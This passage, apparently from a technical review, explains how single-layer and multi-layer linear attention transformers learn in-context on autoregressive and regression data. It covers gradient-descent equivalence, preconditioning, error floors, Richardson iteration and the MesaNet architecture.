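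The departure from plain gradient descent should shrink as sequences get longer. The off-diagonal gradients at the one-step solution grow only like $h$, which is roughly the logarithm of $T$, while the terms that hold the diagonal entries in place and those that penalize off-diagonal entries grow in proportion to $T$. The ratio $h/(T-2)$ falls from 5.3 percent at $T = 100$ to 0.75 percent at $T = 1{,}000$ and 0.1 percent at $T = 10{,}000$. Zheng and colleagues do not prove that the trained weights follow this trend.

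### Preconditioning in regression

Preconditioning is a standard remedy for data that vary more in some directions than in others. A step size that suits a direction with high variance is too small for one with low variance. Preconditioning gives each direction its own step size by multiplying the gradient by a matrix, ideally the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the best single layer of linear attention does this for linear regression. If a prompt has $n$ examples and the Gaussian inputs have variances $s_1, \dots, s_d$ along their principal directions, the loss is lowest when the layer takes one gradient step with step size

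$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}s_i + \frac1n\sum_k s_k}$$

in direction $i$. With two directions of variance 4 and 1 and 20 examples, the step sizes are 0.22 and 0.77. As the number of examples grows, they approach the inverse variances, 0.25 and 1. The sum over all variances makes the steps more cautious when there are few examples. If all variances are equal, all step sizes are too, and the layer performs plain gradient descent.

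Gradient flow also ends at this minimum in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024) likewise found that standard Gaussian inputs give plain gradient descent, while Gaussian data with unequal variances give preconditioned gradient descent. Changing only how the labels depend on the inputs had little effect. When the labels came from a family of nonlinear functions, the best layer still took one plain gradient step on the error of a linear model.

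Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved for the whole course of training, assuming that the task matrices and the input covariance share the same principal directions. Learning speed in each direction grows with the square of its variance, so a direction with twice the variance trains about four times as fast. Training again ends at the preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues found.

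The learned preconditioner is stored in the weights, so it works only for the covariance seen in training. If the variance of the test inputs doubles in every direction, the layer's predictions for long prompts are twice as large as they should be. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proved that training on prompts with varied covariances does not fix this in a single linear layer.

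These results make the conjecture of Zheng and colleagues plausible, but the all-ones case does not fit the analogy well. Averaged over the random $W$, every token after the first has uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and in regression such inputs lead to plain gradient descent. Since there are no differences in scale to correct, the off-diagonal entries in the all-ones case instead use the dependence between tokens in a sequence, which all come from the same $W$ and the same known starting vector. Regression with independent inputs has no such dependence.

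In-context regression can also depart from plain gradient descent because of how the regression weights are distributed. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept the inputs standard Gaussian but let the weights vary around a non-zero mean. A gradient step would then naturally start from that mean, and they proved that a linear attention layer cannot in general reproduce this step, however many heads it has. Adding a trainable starting guess for the query's label makes the step possible with a single head. In the setup of Zheng and colleagues, $W$ averages to zero, so starting from the zero matrix is already natural.

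### Another kind of dependent data

In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied what one layer of linear attention learns from binary Markov chains. These are sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of each state depends only on the previous state. Each example in the prompt is a whole chain, all chains in a prompt share the same transition probabilities, and the layer predicts the last state of a new chain.

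For two-state chains, Ding and colleagues derived the weights that minimize the loss. Some of these are non-zero where the standard regression solution has zeros. Ding and colleagues attribute the additional non-zero weights to dependence within the chains and to states with a non-zero mean. Tokens in the all-ones case also depend on each other, but the mean matters less there, as the next examples show.

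For longer chains, Ding and colleagues treated products of the layer's weights as free parameters, which makes the loss convex and gives it a single minimum. They proved that recovering the layer's weights from such a minimum is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Sometimes no matching weights exist. These problems limit this way of finding the best layer, but they do not show that training must fail, because gradient descent adjusts the weights directly and does not have to recover them from their products.

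They also showed that a stack of layers with these denser weights can be described as preconditioned gradient descent on several objectives at once, including squared error. In a trained ten-layer model, the early layers moved towards a good trade-off between the objectives, but beyond a certain depth all the objective values rose together. Under this description, it is unclear what the later layers are optimizing.

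### Sufficient but not necessary

The emergence condition and the added requirement on third powers are together sufficient for one-step gradient descent to emerge from a suitable diagonal start. The all-ones example shows that some condition on the first token is necessary, but not that it must be this one, since other first tokens might violate the emergence condition and still lead to one-step gradient descent.

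The condition is stricter than necessary. If the first token has a single non-zero coordinate in a random place, and its value is always $c$ rather than $c$ or $-c$, each coordinate has mean $c/d$, which violates the condition. However, every term of the layer's prediction is a product of three tokens, so reversing the sign of $x_1$ reverses the sign of both the prediction and the true next token, and the squared error stays the same. Training is therefore the same with or without the random sign, and it ends in the same one-step gradient descent.

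By the same argument, a zero mean is not enough. A first token that is all ones or all minus ones with equal probability has mean zero, but it gives the same loss as the fixed all-ones token, so plain gradient descent does not emerge.

A tighter condition would involve only fourth- and sixth-order moments, because no others appear in the gradients, but its exact form is unknown. Zheng and colleagues leave the general case to future work because the gradients become much harder to compute once the two blocks are dense.

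## Why one gradient step often predicts badly, and what repairs it

Even with unlimited context, the trained layer predicts accurately only if all non-zero coordinates of the first token have the same absolute value. Gaussian first tokens, the standard example of the emergence condition, don't have this property, and the layer fails to predict 40 percent of the next token's variance when trained on them. The layer doesn't compute the matrix inverse that would correct this error. Deeper models can approximate the inverse, and a purpose-built layer can compute it directly.

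### One step size for every sequence

Zheng and colleagues write the trained layer's prediction as

$$\hat y_t = W\left(\frac{ab}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^{*}\right)x_t .$$

The true next token is $Wx_t$, so the prediction is correct when the matrix in brackets leaves $x_t$ unchanged. As the context grows, the interference from other coordinates fades for almost every $W$, which leaves

$$\hat y_{t,j} \approx ab\,x_{1,j}^2\,x_{t+1,j} .$$

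The layer therefore multiplies each coordinate of the true next token by $ab\,x_{1,j}^2$. The right value of $ab$ is $1/x_{1,j}^2$, which depends on the sequence, but training fixes a single value for all sequences. In the earlier examples, the right value is $1$ for the sequence (1, −1, 1) and $1/4$ for (2, −2, 2). A layer with $ab = 0.2$ predicts −0.2 and −1.6, but the true next tokens are −1 and −2.

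Better training could not fix this, because each term of the layer's output is a product of three tokens. Doubling every token in a sequence therefore multiplies the prediction by eight, whatever the weights, while the true next token only doubles, so no weights can predict correctly for both sequences. If the first token is Gaussian with $d$ coordinates, this mismatch alone makes any such layer leave at least $2/(d+4)$ of the variance unpredicted, or 22 percent when $d = 5$.

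### What happens with Gaussian first tokens

For Gaussian first tokens, Zheng and colleagues proved that the ratio of the predicted to the true coordinate averages 1/5 once training sequences are long enough (Proposition 4.1). The result holds for any variance $\sigma^2$, because $ab$ tends to $1/(5\sigma^2)$ and $x_{1,j}^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. It also holds for any test context length. Their simulations with $\sigma = 0.5$, 1 and 2 gave the same ratio.

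The layer outputs a fifth of the right answer only on average, and the multiplier varies widely between coordinates. In a long context it is 0.2 for a coordinate that starts at one standard deviation, 0.8 at two and 1.8 at three. Half of all coordinates have a multiplier below 0.1, and only about 3 percent have one between 0.8 and 1.2. Multiplying every prediction by five would bring the average multiplier to 1, but the mean squared error would then be ten times the variance, much worse than always predicting zero.

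The mean squared error is a better measure of the failure. With long training sequences and a long test context, the share of the variance that remains unpredicted is

$$1 - \frac{\kappa_1^2}{\kappa_2\,\mathbb{E}[x_{1,j}^2]} .$$

For Gaussian coordinates with unit variance this is $1 - 9/15$, or 40 percent.

The poor predictions don't come from a lack of data. The first two tokens already determine $W$, because $W$ is diagonal and a Gaussian coordinate is almost never exactly zero. Even ordinary least squares, which doesn't assume that $W$ is diagonal, recovers almost every $W$ exactly from $d+1$ tokens.

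### Why one step is enough in regression

A single gradient step solves in-context linear regression when the prompt is long and its inputs are independent Gaussian draws. Averaging $x_ix_i^{*}$ over many such inputs gives their covariance matrix, $\sigma^2I$, which is the same for every prompt, so training can store the correct step size, $1/\sigma^2$, in the weights. In the autoregressive task, the starting vector is drawn only once, and $W$ rotates it to produce each later token. A longer context therefore doesn't average out an unusually large or small starting vector.

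Zheng and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training and regression training lead to different in-context learning. The difference seems to come from the data's scale rather than the training objective. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed that a single linear layer also fails at regression if the input covariance varies between prompts. One gradient step works on autoregressive sequences that all have the same scale.

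### When one step does recover the next token

As training sequences get longer, $ab$ tends to $\kappa_1/\kappa_2$. The recovery condition (Assumption 4.2) is that, for every $x_1$ and $W$,

$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2}\,\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^{*}\,x_t \;\to\; x_t$$

as the context grows. Zheng and colleagues proved in Theorem 4.2 that, given the emergence condition and a diagonal start, this is necessary and sufficient for the trained layer's prediction to converge to the true next token. The theorem comes close to restating the condition, because the proof consists of substituting the limit of $ab$ into the prediction formula.

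The layer multiplies coordinate $j$ by $(\kappa_1/\kappa_2)\,x_{1,j}^2$. For a first token $x_1$ to qualify, this factor must equal 1 wherever $x_{1,j}$ is not zero. All non-zero coordinates of the first tokens, in all sequences, must therefore have the same absolute value $c$. If they do, $\kappa_1/\kappa_2$ equals $1/c^2$, so training produces the correct step size.

The table applies the formula for unpredicted variance to several first tokens that satisfy the emergence condition. The coordinates are independent with unit variance, except in the last row.

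| Coordinates of the first token | Long-sequence $ab$ | Variance left unpredicted |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (heavier tails than Gaussian) | 0.067 | 60% |
| Gaussian | 0.2 | 40% |
| Uniform on an interval around zero | 0.467 | 16% |
| 1 or −1 with equal probability | 1 | 0% |
| One non-zero coordinate, $c$ or $-c$, in a random place | $1/c^2$ | 0% |

The last row is Zheng and colleagues' example. In their simulations with $c = 0.5$, 1 and 2, the trained layer's predictions converged to the true next token. This case is easy because only one coordinate ever moves and the others don't interfere.

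Independent random signs are a less trivial example. They meet the recovery condition for every $W$ except those in which two coordinates rotate at the same speed, because the interference then never fades. The condition as stated requires every $W$, so random signs strictly fail it, but the exceptions have probability zero.

But convergence can be slow. With $d = 5$ and random signs, the mean squared error averaged over the training positions is 17 percent of the variance for sequences of 100 tokens, 3 percent for 1,000 and 0.4 percent for 10,000. For Gaussian first tokens, it falls only from 42 percent at 100 tokens towards the limit of 40 percent.

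Whether training produces a clean mesa-optimizer doesn't determine whether one gradient step predicts accurately. An all-ones first token fails the emergence condition, and training with it doesn't end in plain gradient descent. But all its coordinates have absolute value 1, so one gradient step with a suitable step size predicts these sequences as well as it predicts sequences whose first token has random signs. Training with Gaussian first tokens leads to exact one-step gradient descent, but its predictions are poor.

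### An error floor for noisy sequences

Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, found a similar limit in noisy sequences. Their sequences follow $x_t = Wx_{t-1} + \xi_t$ from $x_0 = 0$, where $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The eigenvalues of $W$ lie between fixed bounds $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$, both between 0 and 1. Cole, Lu and colleagues measured how far the prediction is from $Wx_T$, the best possible guess, for the worst $W$ in this class.

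For one-dimensional sequences, Cole and colleagues proved that this error stays above a positive constant however long the context becomes. The proof covers a restricted class of single-layer models. In these models, the feed-forward matrix after the attention step is the identity, and two key-query parameters are set to zero so that the prediction is a multiple of the current token alone. The remaining parameters must be bounded, but the constant does not depend on the bound. Cole and colleagues expect similar results for general single-layer models and higher dimensions, but did not prove them.

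The floor exists because the scale of the data depends on the number $w$ that the model has to infer. In the long run, $x_t$ has variance $\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$, and the layer multiplies the current token by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-w^2}\,(\alpha_1w + \alpha_2),$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ depend only on the weights. A correct prediction requires this to equal $w$, so the straight line $\alpha_1w + \alpha_2$ would have to match the cubic $w(1-w^2)/\sigma^2$ over a whole interval, which is impossible. A plain gradient step has $\alpha_2 = 0$. If its step size is right for $w = 0.5$, its prediction is almost four times too large for $w = 0.9$.

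Cole and colleagues also proved that deeper models can avoid the floor, by constructing linear transformers whose depth grows in proportion to $\log T$ and whose error is at most of order $\log(T)/T$. Apart from the factor of $\log T$, least squares improves at the same rate with more data. It is still unknown whether some fixed depth would be enough. Both results concern what a model of a given depth can represent, not whether training would find the construction.

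### Supplying the missing inverse

The least-squares prediction is

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_{i+1}x_i^{*}\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^{*}\right)^{-1}x_t .$$

A single linear attention layer computes the first factor and multiplies it by $x_t$, but it replaces the inverse with a fixed step size because it can only add and multiply tokens, and an inverse requires division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) starts from this limitation and constructs a transformer with masked linear attention that gives the exact least-squares answer for a simple regression task.

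Von Oswald and colleagues describe a better remedy than stacking copies of the one-step layer. The earlier layers repeatedly transform the current token until it approximates the inverse in the least-squares formula times $x_t$. One final gradient step then gives nearly the least-squares prediction, with a small penalty on large matrices that keeps the inverse well defined. Stacked copies perform a biased algorithm because each position in an autoregressive model can use only earlier tokens, and the researchers expect this algorithm to be slower than ordinary gradient descent with the same number of steps.

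The iteration behind this construction, which Cole and colleagues also use, is called Richardson iteration. Write $X_t$ for the average of $x_ix_i^{*}$ over the context. Starting from $z_0 = 0$, the model repeats

$$z_{\ell} = z_{\ell-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - X_tz_{\ell-1}),$$

which moves $z_\ell$ towards $X_t^{-1}x_t$ if the step size $\alpha$ is small enough. Each update needs only multiplication and addition, so linear attention can perform it. The remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, which is why a depth of order $\log T$ is enough for Cole and colleagues.

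For the sequences Zheng and colleagues use, coordinate $j$ of the prediction after $k$ iterations in a long context is the true next token's coordinate $j$ multiplied by $1-(1-\alpha x_{1,j}^2)^k$. The table gives this multiplier for unit-variance Gaussian first tokens and $\alpha = 0.2$. One iteration is equivalent to the single gradient step.

| Starting size of the coordinate | 1 iteration | 3 iterations | 10 iterations | 30 iterations |
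|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.80 | 1.51 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Adding layers removes most of the error, but small coordinates converge slowly. Coordinates beyond about 3.2 standard deviations, roughly one in 600, diverge at this value of $\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ would make divergence rarer but convergence slower.

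Von Oswald and colleagues found signs of such an algorithm in trained six-layer linear attention models. The models' errors almost exactly matched those of six steps of the construction, even though the researchers had tuned its few settings for accuracy, not for resemblance to the models. Linear readouts also recovered the product of the inverse and the current token more accurately from later layers. The mechanisms matched less exactly. A formula with 16 parameters per attention head could replace the 3,200 trained ones with almost no loss, but the researchers could not map it exactly onto their construction.

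The mesa-layer is an attention layer that solves the penalized least-squares problem exactly at every position. When a new token arrives, the layer updates the previous matrix inverse instead of computing one from scratch. One mesa-layer did much better than one linear attention layer and slightly better than six. But the original version has to process tokens one after another, which makes training slow on modern hardware.

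### The mesa-layer in language models

To make the layer practical for language, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (*MESANET*, 2025) replaced the sequential update with conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear equations that can handle many positions in parallel. They also let the layer gradually forget old tokens. They compared models of up to a billion parameters with transformers and with other recurrent models, which compress the context into a fixed-size memory. All models had the same training data and basic architecture.

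At the training length of 2,048 tokens, the billion-parameter MesaNet predicted text better than the earlier recurrent models and about as well as the transformer on average. It did better than the transformer for more than 512 tokens at the start of a sequence, and worse later. On tasks that require retrieving information from the context, it scored 41.8 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for the best earlier recurrent model and 52.3 percent for the transformer. On word-unscrambling tasks with 100 examples in the prompt, it scored 10.1 percent and the transformer 7.0 percent.

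The layer needs more computation at inference than other recurrent layers. Most experiments used 30 solver steps per prediction, but stopping once the solution was accurate enough reduced this to about nine on average, with little loss in performance.

These results show that solving least squares exactly is useful in a language model. They are not evidence that ordinary language models do it, because the designers built the solver in and training determined only which problems it solves. The transformer was also much better at retrieval, which suggests that softmax attention does something on text that a least-squares fit with a fixed-size memory does not.

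### Do ordinary transformers work this way?

The best evidence that transformers learn the multi-layer construction comes from small models trained on synthetic sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues trained standard softmax transformers with three and seven layers on plain tokens from linear systems. The models' errors fell with context length in almost the same way as those of the construction with three and seven steps. When the tokens had high enough dimension, replacing any one softmax layer except the first with a linear layer trained to imitate it barely changed accuracy. The first layer needs the softmax to copy neighbouring tokens together.

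For regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that accuracy improves from layer to layer at a rate typical of Newton's method, which converges much faster than plain gradient descent. Such comparisons show which algorithm's errors are similar to the model's, but several algorithms can produce similar errors on the training distribution.

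The difference between a trained transformer and least squares is clearer when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Naim, Bolte and Asher, in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer softmax transformers to fit polynomials from noiseless examples, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. On straight lines from these same ranges, the mean squared error was about 0.000009. It rose to 0.04 when the coefficients ranged from −2 to 2, and to 27 when they ranged from −10 to 10. Least squares was exact in all three cases.

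This failure is also evidence against gradient descent with a fixed step size. If all the labels in the prompt are ten times larger, gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, makes predictions that are ten times larger, so a model using it should not have had trouble with larger coefficients. When Naim and colleagues rescaled the labels directly, the transformers' predictions grew too little, partly because these models normalize their final activations, which limits how large a prediction can be. But models trained without this normalization failed in much the same way, as did models trained with linear attention instead of softmax.

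*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar evidence from Hill and colleagues, whose transformers learned in-context least squares but failed when the distribution of prompts changed. It concludes that the mechanism behind in-context learning is unsettled even for the simple functions where it works. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also says it is unclear whether findings about simplified models carry over to standard transformers, because the architectures differ and a model that can express an algorithm may not learn it from data.
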